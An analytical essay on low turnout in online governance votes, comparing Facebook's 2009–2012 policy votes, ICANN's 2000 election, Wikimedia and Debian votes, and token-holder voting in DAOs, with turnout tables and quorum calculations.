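Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents and 79,731 supported the new ones. Turnout was 0.067% of one billion users. The next day, Schrage announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that Facebook would adopt the new documents. The company continued to invite comments on new policies. In a 2017 manifesto, Zuckerberg mentioned building "a worldwide voting system", but Robertson noted that he did not explain how Facebook would inform users or get them to take part.

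### What the turnout figures show

| Vote | Voters | Users | Turnout | Share for Facebook's proposal | Voters needed for a binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 665,654 | about 200 million | 0.33% | 74% | 60 million (90 times as many) |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | about 900 million | 0.038% | 13% | 270 million (790 times as many) |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | over 1 billion | 0.067% | 12% | 300 million (450 times as many) |

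These percentages are so small that several press reports misplaced the decimal point. Weinstein's mailing-list post *Whopping .00038% of Facebook users vote on data use policy change* passed on an Ars Technica headline that made June 2012 turnout a hundred times too low. Benton Institute's *Facebook Holds a Vote and Turnout is Low* put the same turnout at "under four percent", about a hundred times too high. Talking Points Memo first gave the December figure as 67 tenths of one percent, then corrected it to 67 thousandths. The choice of denominator matters much less. Engelmann and colleagues use 1.06 billion active users for December, which gives 0.063% instead of 0.067%.

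Between the 2009 vote and the June 2012 vote, the number of voters fell by about half while Facebook's membership grew to 4.5 times its earlier size, so turnout fell to about a ninth of its 2009 level. Turnout rose by three-quarters in December 2012 but was still only a fifth of the 2009 level. Because 3,218 more people voted in December 2012 than in 2009, the lower turnout in December was due entirely to membership growth.

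Turnout was already a third of one percent in the first vote, when the process was new and Facebook had advertised it on every profile. It fell overall across the three votes, but an explanation has to account mainly for the low starting point, so the votes are a poor example of turnout collapse.

### What happened when a vote missed the threshold

Facebook's turnout threshold had the opposite effect from Italy's, which lets opponents of a change win by staying home. If turnout was below 30%, Facebook could make the change however people voted, so opponents gained nothing by abstaining. To stop the December 2012 changes, they needed about 300 million people to vote and a majority of those to vote against. Supporters could have gained from a boycott, but turnout was so far below the threshold that they did not need one.

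By December 2012, users had little reason to hope that Facebook would follow an advisory result, since the company had overruled 87% of voters six months earlier. Yet the number of voters nearly doubled. Some people may have voted to protest, whatever effect they expected, and others may have first heard of a vote through the email.

### Facebook's explanation

Facebook said it had told its users about the votes and few wanted to take part. The 2009 vote supports this view best. A spokesman had promised that voting would take "a couple of clicks", and a notice appeared on every user's home page, yet MediaPost reports that fewer than 1% of those who saw it voted. At the time, a group protesting against the new terms and the site's new layout had 2.7 million members. Even if every voter had belonged to that group, three-quarters of its members would not have voted. Facebook's spokesman suggested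 that the new documents had satisfied the group's concerns. In December 2012 the company sent its billion emails and the press covered the vote widely, but turnout was still below 0.1%.

Facebook could also argue that so few people should not decide for everyone else. Schrage called the June voters a "small and unrepresentative percentage" of users, according to Netimperative's *Facebook ignores own user poll on privacy due to 'low turnout'* (2012). Hundreds of thousands of voters are far more than an opinion poll needs, but people who choose to vote can differ from other users, however many vote. Facebook also answered to regulators more than it had in 2009. By June 2012 it had agreed to regular privacy audits under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and as a newly public company it was overseen by the US securities regulator.

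The discussion around the votes was often uninformed. Engelmann and colleagues analyzed 5,269 comments from the weeks around the last vote and found many copied texts, including declarations meant to stop Facebook from using the poster's data, which had no such effect. Jules Polonetsky, director of an industry-backed think tank, had praised the voting plan in 2009 as a dramatic step forward. By November 2012, Polonetsky was calling it a "noble experiment" that had not led to informed debate (Ortutay, 2012, *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*).

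### The critics' explanation

Critics replied that Facebook had designed votes that its users could not win. Five computer scientists at the University of Cambridge made this argument before the first vote and called the plan "democracy theatre" (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009, *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*). They pointed out that Facebook controlled the publicity, the timing, the ballot options and the definition of an active user. They found no justification for the 30% threshold and thought it was probably unrealistic.

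Weiss (2012) reported in *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* that EPIC also objected to the threshold and the one-week voting period. The short voting period made the threshold harder to meet, because a person who visited Facebook once a month counted as active but had only about a one in four chance of visiting during a seven-day vote. According to DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012), people could count as active without visiting facebook.com at all.

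The threshold may also have discouraged people from voting, since the earlier votes had shown that a binding result was out of reach. If so, low turnout is a poor measure of how much users cared.

Learning what the vote was about took far longer than voting. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* estimated that in 2009 it took an hour to work out how the two sets of documents differed, and described the stakes as low because the dispute was over a website's small print. In June 2012, the new document that Schaeffer examined was 37,000 characters long, and users had to read both versions to find the changes. The theory of rational ignorance predicts that hardly anyone will do this. Engelmann and colleagues add that even users who read both versions could not approve one change and reject another.

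Many users also said they had not heard about the votes in time. Schrems complained that in June Facebook "hid the polling center". In December, some commenters wrote that the email had landed in a spam folder or a little-used Facebook inbox, where they found it only after the vote had closed. Engelmann and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections, in which messages showing people which of their friends had voted raised turnout. They argue that Facebook did not use such methods for its own votes. Facebook did let voters tell their friends in all three votes, but in 2012, at least, voters had to choose to do so.

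Critics also complained that Facebook had announced the end of voting just before Thanksgiving, when Americans would be busy. John Simpson, quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Facebook (Un)Rocks The Vote*, believed the timing was deliberate. But the holiday fell during the comment period, which still drew nearly three times as many comments as it needed, and voting began more than a week later.

The critics' best evidence that users cared comes from outside the votes. EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) reports that Facebook backed down over Beacon, a marketing program, in 2007 after 50,000 users signed a petition, and over its terms of service in 2009 after 150,000 joined a protest group. The 589,141 votes in December 2012 did not make it back down. BuzzFeed cited the popularity of the copied privacy declarations as a sign that users cared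 deeply about their data, even if they did not vote. But copying a paragraph takes no study, so the declarations show that people were worried about privacy, but not that they wanted to help write the rules.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

People may have stayed away because they did not know about the votes, did not care, or cared but expected to have no effect. Any of these would lead to low turnout. Facebook's explanation relies on people not caring and the critics' on the other two reasons, though critics who stress the low stakes partly agree with Facebook.

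The published figures suggest that better publicity would not have been enough. Facebook added a mass email for the December 2012 vote, and 326,240 more people voted than in June. Even if the email caused the whole increase, it brought in only about one voter for every 3,000 messages. The question also mattered more in December, so the email's effect was probably smaller than that.

More time would not have closed the gap either. Guynn reports that about 300,000 people had voted by noon on the third day. The rest voted over five days, at about 74,000 a day. If that pace had continued for the rest of a month-long vote, about 2.4 million people would have voted, or 0.24% of users.

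The effect of the threshold is much harder to judge. At the actual turnout, only a threshold below 0.067% would have made the December result binding, but a lower threshold might have brought out more voters by giving them a realistic chance of winning. Facebook had said in 2009 that it might lower the threshold, and doing so for one vote would have tested this. Turnout of several percent would have supported the critics, while turnout below 1% even with a threshold users could reach would have made Facebook's explanation much stronger.

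Facebook could also have counted how many people opened the email, reached the ballot page, opened the documents and then voted. If few people reached the page, the likely cause would be poor notice or lack of interest. If many reached it but left without voting, the length of the documents would be a more likely cause. The company could have tested these explanations by giving randomly chosen users a one-page summary, or a notice at the top of the home page instead of an email, and comparing how many in each group voted. It had already taken part in an experiment of this kind on 61 million people. Facebook could also have asked a random sample of non-voters whether they had heard of the vote, which documents they preferred, and whether they believed the company would follow the result.

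## Elections among registered members: ICANN, Wikimedia and Debian

Facebook gave a vote to everyone who had recently used the site. Other bodies limit the vote to people who have registered or done a certain amount of work, and their turnout is usually far higher, partly because a registration requirement excludes most uninterested people from the count of eligible voters. Three of these bodies restrict voting in different ways: ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses; Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia; and Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system.

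### ICANN's worldwide election of 2000

ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers) began in 1998 as a private nonprofit to take over managing domain names from the US government. Its bylaws provided for an "At-Large" membership of ordinary internet users, who would elect just under half of its directors. In 2000 these members elected five directors, one for each region of the world.

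Anyone could apply online between February 25 and July 31. ICANN then emailed each applicant a member number and a password, and sent a PIN by post. Applicants became voting members only if they entered all three on the website by September 8. The board had required at least 5,000 members for the election to go ahead, since many people doubted that users would care about domain names. More than 158,000 people applied, according to news releases from ICANN (2000).

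| Region | Applied | Activated membership | Voted | Turnout of activated members | Voters as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | 16.5% |
| Asia/Australia/Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | 18.9% |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | 31.5% |
| Latin America/Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | 21.6% |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | 16.0% |
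| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | 21.5% |

Turnout was 44.5%, which looked like a success because the company that ran the ballot said that elections of this type usually drew 13% to 18%. But some observers had expected nearly all of these members to vote, since they had already filled in a form, waited for a letter and typed in three codes.

ICANN's turnout was tiny as a share of everyone who used the internet. Mondaq's *ICANN committee refines governance reform proposal* (2002) put the number of users at 500 million, and 34,035 voters is 0.007% of that. There were fewer users in 2000, but even 300 million would give only 0.011%. Both figures are well below the 0.038% of Facebook's users who voted in June 2012, though ICANN's turnout among members was more than a thousand times Facebook's.

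Technical failures also kept people out. Observers from the Carter Center, an American organization that monitors elections, wrote in their *Report on the Global, On-line, Direct Elections* that ICANN's server was so overloaded late in the registration period that an unknown number of people could not apply, and that the voting system broke down twice. The voting failures probably mattered less, because ICANN counted about 2,800 members who got an error message in the first twelve hours, and 2,685 of them came back and voted.

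### Registration drives and national competition

On May 22, 2000, Germany had 4,107 applicants for ICANN at-large membership and Japan had 338. McCullagh (2000), in *ICANN at-large members sorted by country, as of May 22*, attributed the German figure to a registration campaign by the weekly magazine *Der Spiegel*. In Japan, the low figure led people to fear that the country would lose the one board seat that a Japanese director then held.

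According to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), Japanese companies then emailed their employees to ask them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. A banner on Yahoo! Japan linked to a campaign site that appealed to the national interest. Applications from Japan rose to 20,261 by July 19 and 38,931 by July 31. China had 71 applicants on July 19 and 28,732 a week later, after its domain registry apparently began its own campaign, with a free computer as a prize.

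The Japanese government and several large companies supported Masanobu Katoh, who won 13,913 of the region's 17,745 votes (78%). China had 36% of the region's applicants, but the two Chinese candidates received only 14% of the votes, because few Chinese applicants activated their membership. The researchers suggested that PIN letters arrived too late, or that ICANN removed people who had registered as a group from the same address.

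In the ICANN election, turnout was lowest in North America, which had the closest race, with five rounds of eliminations, and reached 46% in Asia, where the winner had a landslide. In theory, turnout should be higher in a close contest. Organized campaigns probably explain much of this pattern, because employees whose company asks them to vote have a reason to do so however unlikely they are to decide the result.

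The drives also affected who could stand. Candidates whom ICANN's nominating committee had not chosen needed endorsements from 2% of the activated members in their region, so each new Japanese member raised the number of endorsements that candidates elsewhere in Asia needed. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements and missed the ballot because ICANN had set the minimum at 768. The researchers calculated that 2% of the membership was 764.92, and they could not explain the higher number.

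### Why ICANN dropped direct elections

Low turnout was not the main reason. The election drew far more interest than ICANN expected, and much of the later criticism was about how organizers had generated that interest. ICANN said some outreach campaigns had greatly overstated its powers.

A committee under Carl Bildt reviewed the election the following year. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) rejected email addresses as the basis for a vote because the committee saw no way to be even moderately confident that such an election was free of fraud and of capture, meaning a takeover by an organized group. Checking identities by post would reduce the risk but might ruin ICANN financially. The committee proposed letting individuals who held a domain name and paid a fee elect six of 19 directors. It had also struggled to interest people in the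 question, receiving just over 1,100 forum comments from eight months of work and 16 outreach events.

ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, objected to the whole idea of direct elections. In the *President's Report* (2002), he argued that ICANN's job was to keep the naming system stable and that it had no mandate to invent "new institutions of global democracy". A mailing-list post by nettime's_roving_reporter (2002) quotes him as calling the At-Large concept "flawed from the beginning". Lynn wanted governments to have seats on the board instead. A board committee rejected that proposal in May 2002, but later that year ICANN adopted new bylaws that ended direct elections and gave users an advisory committee. CircleID's *The At-Large*, a member's account, describes how some members had already left in anger over the plans.

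Users could still comment on proposals, but their comments may have had little influence. For *A Study on Public Participation in ICANN*, Palfrey, Chen and colleagues reviewed about 100,000 posts to ICANN's mailing lists and forums. They found no strong correlation between what commenters wanted and what the board decided.

### Wikimedia's board elections

The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the servers and manages the money behind Wikipedia and its sister projects. Volunteers who have edited enough can vote on some of its board seats without registering for the election. Recent elections have required at least 300 edits in total and 20 in roughly the past six months. Since a small share of editors make most of the edits, this rule excludes the great majority of accounts, and people who only read can't vote.

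In 2021, 19 candidates competed for four seats, and the Wikimedia Foundation (2021) counted 6,873 votes, from about 10% of eligible editors. In 2024, close to 6,000 people voted. Turnout among qualified editors is far lower than among ICANN's members, although making 300 edits takes much more work than activating a membership. Wikimedia's editors qualified by editing an encyclopedia rather than by signing up to vote, as ICANN's members did, and many of them may know little about the foundation that runs it.

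The foundation and its affiliates (independent groups such as national chapters) have also limited the choice of candidates. In 2022 the affiliates cut the field to six before the community voted on two seats (Wikimedia Foundation, 2022). A proposal from August 2026 would go further by requiring candidates to have considerable experience in governance or community roles, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers. An ordinary member who had never held an office could not stand. The rule might produce more capable directors, but it could also lower turnout, because editors have less reason to vote if nobody on the ballot represents their views.

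### The Movement Charter vote of 2024

The attempt to ratify the Movement Charter was the clearest test of how much a Wikimedia vote counts. The charter would have divided power between the foundation's staff and the volunteers, and volunteers and foundation representatives had worked on it since 2021. Control over spending was also at stake. The movement had $250 million in assets and $180 million in annual revenue in the latest year reported, according to The Signpost (2024).

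To pass, the charter needed 55% of the votes of individual editors and 55% of the votes of affiliates (The Signpost, 2024), as well as approval from the foundation's board. Each vote also had a participation threshold. The Charter Electoral Commission's *Wikimedia Movement Charter ratification voting results* (2024) reports that both votes reached it, with 2,451 individuals and 129 affiliate representatives taking part. If about as many editors were eligible as in 2021, turnout among individuals was less than 4%, and the threshold must have been lower still.

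About 73% of individuals and 84% of affiliates who voted yes or no supported the Movement Charter, above the required 55%. The charter still failed because the Wikimedia Foundation's board had rejected it on July 8, the day before voting closed. The board's chair announced the decision in *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter* (Tymkiv, 2024), a week before the commission published the count.

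Facebook had also overruled a large majority, but its stated reason was that too few people had voted. At Wikimedia, the vote met every condition that voters could control, but the board used a veto that the rules had always given it, so higher turnout would have made no formal difference. Editors who remember this have less reason to study the next proposal.

### Debian's square-root quorum

Debian's roughly 1,000 developers elect a project leader every year and can decide almost anything else by a vote called a general resolution. Newcomers become developers by maintaining software packages or doing other work the project considers worthwhile, and existing members decide whom to admit.

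Debian's constitution (2022) sets the quorum at 3Q, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers. For 1,000 developers, the quorum is 47.4, so an option needs 48 supporters, or 4.8% of developers. Under Facebook's 30% rule, more than 300 would have to vote.

The gap between Debian's quorum and a percentage quorum widens as a community grows. If membership rises a hundredfold, Debian's quorum rises tenfold, while a percentage quorum rises a hundredfold.

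| Members | Debian's quorum (3Q) | As a share of members | 30% of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 47.4 | 4.7% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 0.15% | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 47,434 | 0.005% | 300 million |

Facebook's users would have met Debian's quorum in all three of their votes. In December 2012, 589,141 people voted to keep the existing documents, about 12 times the number the formula would have required. Under the same formula, Asian candidates in the ICANN election would have needed 294 endorsements instead of 768, and Wu would have been on the ballot.

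One way to justify a square root uses the coin-toss model. Suppose 47 of 1,000 members want the same thing and the other 953 vote at random. The random votes mostly cancel out, typically leaving a margin of about 31 votes in one direction or the other, so the 47 would get their way about 93% of the time even if everyone voted. A united group of that size therefore has a fair claim to decide when the others have no view. The claim is much weaker if the others share a view they haven't expressed, and real voters often do lean the same way.

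Debian's quorum is an approval threshold, so opponents gain nothing from a boycott. Voters rank the options, including "None of the above", and an option is eliminated unless at least 3Q voters rank it above "None of the above".

### Turnout at Debian since 1999

Debian (2026) lists leader elections since 1999, when 208 of 347 developers (60%) voted. Turnout was 52% in 2005 and 36% in 2009. Since 2014 it has varied between 28% and 45% without a clear trend. In April 2026, 347 of 1,039 developers voted (33%), a good turnout for an election with only one candidate, Sruthi Chandran.

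Growth in the number of developers explains the early decline in turnout, since that number nearly tripled between 1999 and 2005 while the number of voters only more than doubled. It does not explain the later decline, because from 2005 to 2026 the number of developers rose by only 8% while the number of voters fell from 504 to 347. Debian is therefore a better example of falling turnout than Facebook, where membership growth was the main cause. Debian's turnout stopped falling at around a third of developers, and every election has still drawn more than five times the quorum.

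Turnout can rise when a question is contested. In August 2026, 425 of Debian's 1,045 developers (41%) voted on whether contributors may use large language models (LLMs) in their work for the project (Debian, 2026). That was 78 more than had voted in the leader election four months earlier. The ballot had eight proposals, ranging from an outright ban to broad permission, so an informed choice took effort. One developer, who had stayed out of the debate partly because it was disheartening, found it hard to form an opinion on each proposal but did so anyway (*Programming and GR 2026 002*, 2026). Hertzog (2026), in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, also found the choice difficult and was glad that the ballot was secret.

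The winning text, reproduced in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit and encourages them to disclose their use of AI without requiring it. All eight proposals met the quorum of 48.5, including the ban, which 144 developers ranked above "None of the above". But the ban failed to win the required majority. It would have changed one of Debian's founding documents, so it needed three supporters for every opponent, and 257 developers opposed it.

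Requiring membership does not guarantee high turnout in comparable bodies. The Django Software Foundation (DSF), which supports a tool for building websites, reported that 50.2% of individual members voted in its 2026 board election. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs a large archive of fan fiction, counted 2,197 voters among 15,138 eligible members in its 2025 election (OTW, 2025). That was a turnout of 14.5%, down from 22.8% a year earlier. OTW members join by donating, and many probably care more about supporting the archive than governing it.

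### May an interested minority decide?

Some people don't see low turnout as a problem. If the members who vote are the ones who understand an issue and care about it, the result may be better than if everyone voted.

The argument from competence is strongest when the question has a right answer. Suppose 100 members have studied a technical proposal and each has a 70% chance of choosing the better option, while 900 others can only guess. If only the 100 vote, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If all 1,000 vote, the guesses add noise and the majority is right about 90% of the time. If a misleading headline lowers each guesser's chance of being right to 48%, the majority's chance falls to about 55%.

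The argument from intensity concerns interests. Suppose a rule would bring 600 members $1 each and cost 400 members $5 each. With full turnout it passes by 600 to 400, although the losses are more than three times the gains. If the members with only $1 at stake don't bother to vote, it fails. Abstention can therefore make the result reflect how much people care, which equally weighted votes alone cannot do.

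The ICANN election doesn't fit well with the assumption behind both arguments, that the people who vote are the ones who know and care. Many Asian members had little idea what ICANN did, according to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, and some voted as their employer had instructed. Voting was also harder for some people for reasons unrelated to their interest. African users faced slow post and expensive connections, and ICANN never translated the rules into Portuguese. Only 41% of African applicants activated their membership, compared with 65% of Europeans. Low turnout under these conditions partly reflects how hard it was for some people to vote.

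Debian fits the assumption much better. Its developers all work on the system, and voting is easy for people who already use the project's mailing lists. The result of the AI vote would also have held if non-voters' preferences had differed moderately from voters'. The winning proposal beat its closest rival, which asked contributors to disclose substantial use of AI, by 203 to 148, or 58% to 42% of those with a preference between the two. Another 620 developers did not vote. If the same share of them had a preference, they would have had to favor the rival by about 55% to 45% to reverse the result. A 13-point gap between voters and non-voters is possible, but the count provides no evidence of one.

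Decisions made by a minority are harder to defend when they affect people who were never entitled to vote. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study started from the principle that people affected by a decision should take part in it or be represented. The researchers accepted that this gives the public little claim on a purely private company, but argued that ICANN manages a public resource. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee thought that most users mainly wanted a stable internet and would tacitly approve of any arrangement that provided one. This may be true, but silence is weak evidence for it, because turnout figures do not distinguish users who are content from those who have never heard of ICANN or could not register.

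How much this matters depends partly on whether people can leave. Debian's users have no vote, but they can switch to another free operating system, or copy Debian's software and change it. A vote by users could not achieve much, because Debian's constitution obliges no volunteer to do any particular work. These facts give the developers a strong claim to decide among themselves. Wikipedia's readers can also copy its text, but they could not easily rebuild its community of editors, and their donations pay for most of the budget that the charter dispute was about. Internet users can hardly avoid ICANN's decisions, because nearly everyone relies on the same domain name system. The claim of an interested minority to decide for everyone else is therefore weakest at ICANN, even though the 44.5% turnout in its election was higher than in Wikimedia's charter vote or either of Debian's votes in 2026.

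## Token-holder votes in decentralized autonomous organizations

Voters at ICANN, Wikimedia and Debian had little money at stake, and both Facebook and the Wikimedia Foundation's board could overrule a large majority. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) differ on both points. A DAO's members vote with tokens that they can also sell, and its rules run as code on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. If people skip votes because little is at stake or because the result may not count, turnout in DAOs should be high.

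In *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024) report over 13,000 DAOs, with 11.1 million token holders and $24.5 billion in their treasuries. Many run financial services. For example, Uniswap's members govern a cryptocurrency exchange, and Compound's govern a lending service.

### How a proposal passes

A DAO may sell its tokens, pay contributors with them or give them away. In September 2020, Uniswap gave tokens to more than 250,000 blockchain addresses that had used its exchange. Most DAOs count one vote per token instead of one per person. Many also require holders to register before they can vote. At Uniswap and Compound, holders register by delegating their tokens' voting power to themselves or to someone else.

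The steps for passing a proposal vary between DAOs. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) describes the process at the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses. A member raises an idea on a forum and then writes a draft for others to discuss. The draft goes to a vote on Snapshot, a website most DAOs use, where voting is free. If it passes and would change the DAO's code, it needs a second vote on the blockchain, and only someone with at least 100,000 delegated tokens (0.1% of all ENS tokens) can start that vote.

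To pass, a proposal usually needs a majority and enough votes in favor to reach a quorum. The code then carries out the decision, usually after a delay of one to three days so that opponents can withdraw their money first.

Vote results are not binding in every DAO. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. Half held their formal votes on a blockchain, where anyone can execute a successful proposal. The other half voted on Snapshot and relied on a few trusted people to carry out the decision, which those people could refuse to do.

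### Turnout by holders and by tokens

Published turnout figures for DAOs range from 1% to 80%, mostly because researchers use different denominators. The lowest figures are shares of token holders. *Slaying the Dragon*, a review of DAO research (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), cites a 2023 paper in which turnout fell to between 1% and 2% of eligible voters in the latest votes examined. Given its age, that finding is weak evidence about turnout today. The review also cites a 2025 study that found an average participation rate of 6.3%.

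Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues counted addresses in 50 DAOs up to April 2025 (*Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, 2025). Of 4,524,205 members, 317,317 (7%) had voted at least once. In the median DAO, 4.16% of members had ever voted or made a proposal. Turnout in a single vote must usually be lower than this, since few members vote every time. The sample also left out DAOs with little recent activity. Smaller DAOs tended to have higher participation.

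Turnout is much higher when measured by share of tokens. Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet (2025), in *Democracy for DAOs*, found that an average of 64% of voting power was used in votes at 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain with its own system for creating DAOs. They also cite earlier studies of four DAOs on Ethereum, the blockchain most large DAOs use, which found lower figures, from 29% at Gitcoin to 39% at ENS.

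Even these figures leave out most tokens. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that 36 of their 48 DAOs required registration. On average, holders had registered only 21% of outstanding tokens, a count that excludes tokens in the treasury and those still locked up for staff and investors. At both Uniswap and Compound, registered tokens made up 19.2% of all tokens issued. An earlier study of these two DAOs had found that about a third of delegated tokens were used to vote. If both figures held at the same time, only about 6% of all tokens were used to vote.

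| Who or what took part | Denominator | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders in the latest votes in a 2023 paper | Eligible holders | 1–2% | Balietti and colleagues |
| Addresses that had ever voted, 50 DAOs | All members | 7% | Meneguzzo and colleagues |
| Tokens at Uniswap and Compound | All tokens issued | about 6% | Calculated from the two figures above |
| Tokens at Uniswap and Compound | Delegated tokens | 33% | Earlier study cited by Okutan and colleagues |
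| Voting power in 14 Internet Computer DAOs | All voting power, which requires locked tokens | 64% | Okutan and colleagues |

Han and colleagues report that participation in DAOs is about as low as participation among individual shareholders. Balietti and colleagues contrast the 6.3% average with participation of 70% to 80% at traditional corporations, but big investment funds cast many of the votes there. Individual shareholders are therefore a fairer comparison for small token holders.

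Okutan and colleagues cite a study of nine Ethereum DAOs in which less than 1% of token holders typically voted. Early participation did not last, and it fell drastically even at Yearn Finance, which had started with more engaged members.

### What a larger stake does to the calculus

In a DAO, the more tokens a person holds, the greater their chance of deciding the result (p in the calculus of voting) and their benefit from winning (B).

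Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens worth $50 each, and the better option in a vote would add $1 to the value of each token. Other members cast 3 million votes, and the share in favor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. Their margin is then between 600,000 votes against and 600,000 in favor. A person with 10 tokens, worth $500, has a 1 in 120,000 chance (p) of changing the result and would gain $10 (B), so pB is less than a hundredth of a cent. For a person with 10,000 tokens, a thousand times as many, p is 1 in 120 and B is $10,000, so pB is about $83, a million times as much.

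One study that Okutan and colleagues cite put the average cost of a vote at Compound at $7.88. At that price, voting in the example is worthwhile only for someone with more than about 3,000 tokens, worth some $150,000. A financial stake therefore doesn't solve low turnout when ownership is spread over many people. It gives large holders a strong reason to vote but leaves small holders with about as little reason as Facebook's users had.

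The distribution of votes mostly fits this prediction. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each held more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76% of the voting power. But they report that holders with enough tokens to change a result rarely do so, which the calculation does not predict.

Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, offers a possible reason. Many investors hold so many different tokens that following every DAO would take too much time. Some also own the tokens of competing DAOs, so a decision that helps one of their holdings may hurt another. For such an investor, B can be close to zero even if their tokens are worth a lot of money.

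Many owners also give up their votes when they deposit tokens with an exchange or lending service. In 14 of the 36 DAOs that required registration, these services held more tokens than were registered to vote. In 2022 Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, registered its customers' tokens at Uniswap. It withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Turnout would have risen if Binance had voted, but one company would have been deciding for its customers.

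### Free votes and paid votes at Uniswap

Uniswap provides some evidence on how much the cost of voting matters. It normally holds a free vote on Snapshot before the formal vote on the blockchain, where voters pay a transaction fee. Pahari and colleagues found that more people took part in the free votes, but people cast many more tokens in the paid ones. The fee is the same for small and large holders, so it takes up a much larger share of a small holder's possible gain.

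The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fee, since only the paid vote is official. Large holders may skip the trial vote because it decides nothing, and some small holders may skip the official vote because they feel they have already had their say. A cleaner test would refund the fee for a random half of the holders in the same official vote. Still, more people voted when it was free, even though the result wasn't binding, which supports the calculus. Removing the fee would not be enough for high turnout, since Facebook's votes were also free and turnout was still low.

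### Rewards and automatic following

The 64% figure for the Internet Computer is the best evidence that a DAO can have high participation. It comes from a study of more than 3,000 proposals up to September 2024. One of the study's three authors works at DFINITY, the organization behind that blockchain.

The difference from Ethereum is partly due to measuring turnout only among members who have locked up tokens, which they must do before they can vote. These people are probably more interested than the average holder. Voting is also free, since the developers of each application pay the computing costs, and most of these DAOs reward participation with newly issued tokens. Finally, members can choose a group to follow on each topic, and the software votes for them with the majority of that group, or abstains if there is no majority.

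Okutan and colleagues credit free voting, rewards and following for the high participation but do not measure their separate effects. Comparing the DAOs that pay rewards with those that don't would be a first step.

Some of the study's findings hint that automatic following is important. Participation was typically lower for critical proposals, such as those that spend treasury funds, than for others, although more is at stake. The study's explanation is that following takes more effort to set up for critical proposals. If most members were reading proposals and deciding for themselves, the important ones should have attracted more votes.

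The speed of decisions is further evidence of this. ICPanda, a DAO for a joke cryptocurrency, decided on proposals in an average of 3.8 hours, although the normal voting period is at least four days. A proposal can pass early only if more than half of all voting power supports it. Hardly any community could get half its members to read a proposal within four hours, so the votes must have come mainly from automatic following or from a few very large holders.

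Participation in these DAOs has also risen since they started. At OpenChat, a messaging service, it went from 52% in January 2024 to 71% that September. Following could explain such a rise, since an instruction given once keeps producing votes. Rewards could too, and the two probably reinforce each other, because a member can set up following in a few minutes and then collect rewards without reading anything.

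Rewards act as an increase in D, the benefit a voter gets whatever the outcome. They can raise turnout, but they give voters no reason to learn about the options, because a careless vote earns as much as a careful one. The 64% therefore measures how much voting power took part, and it could include many votes from people who never considered the proposals. If AI agents voted for absent members, turnout would likewise not show how many members had considered the proposals.

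### What delegation does to participation and power

On Ethereum, delegation is the main way to count members who don't want to vote themselves. When a delegate votes, all the tokens delegated to them are counted, so turnout measured in tokens rises even if no more people have studied the proposal.

Many members don't delegate their vote to anyone else. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) mapped the delegations in five DAOs up to June 2025. At Uniswap, 92% were from an account to itself, which is how a person registers to vote. The figure was 83% at Compound but only 29% at ENS, where 6,614 accounts had chosen the same delegate.

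Delegated voting power was very concentrated. At Compound, 13 delegates controlled more than half of it, and at Uniswap, 16 did. At ENS, one delegate held half. Only 4.1% of all ENS tokens were registered to vote in September 2025, so a delegate with about 2% of all tokens could match all the other registered voters combined.

Messias and Ide blame part of this concentration on websites such as Tally, where members choose delegates from a list they can sort by voting power. Delegates at the top are easiest to find, so they attract more delegations and stay there.

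Messias and Ide conclude that delegation worsens the existing inequality among token owners, but their figures for Uniswap are ambiguous. Eight or fewer addresses held half of its tokens, while the top 16 delegates held half of the delegated voting power. The two counts are hard to compare because the first probably includes the treasury, which held 37% of the tokens and did not vote.

In their study of centralization, Pahari and colleagues made a more direct comparison between the ten largest delegates and the ten largest direct voters. In a fifth of the DAOs, the delegates had over five percentage points more of the voting power. The gap was 19.5 points at Gitcoin but negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation. Holders can generally delegate to only one person. The exception was 0x, which lets holders split their tokens among several delegates, and delegation did not increase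 concentration there. The design of a delegation system therefore seems to matter as much as whether a DAO has one.

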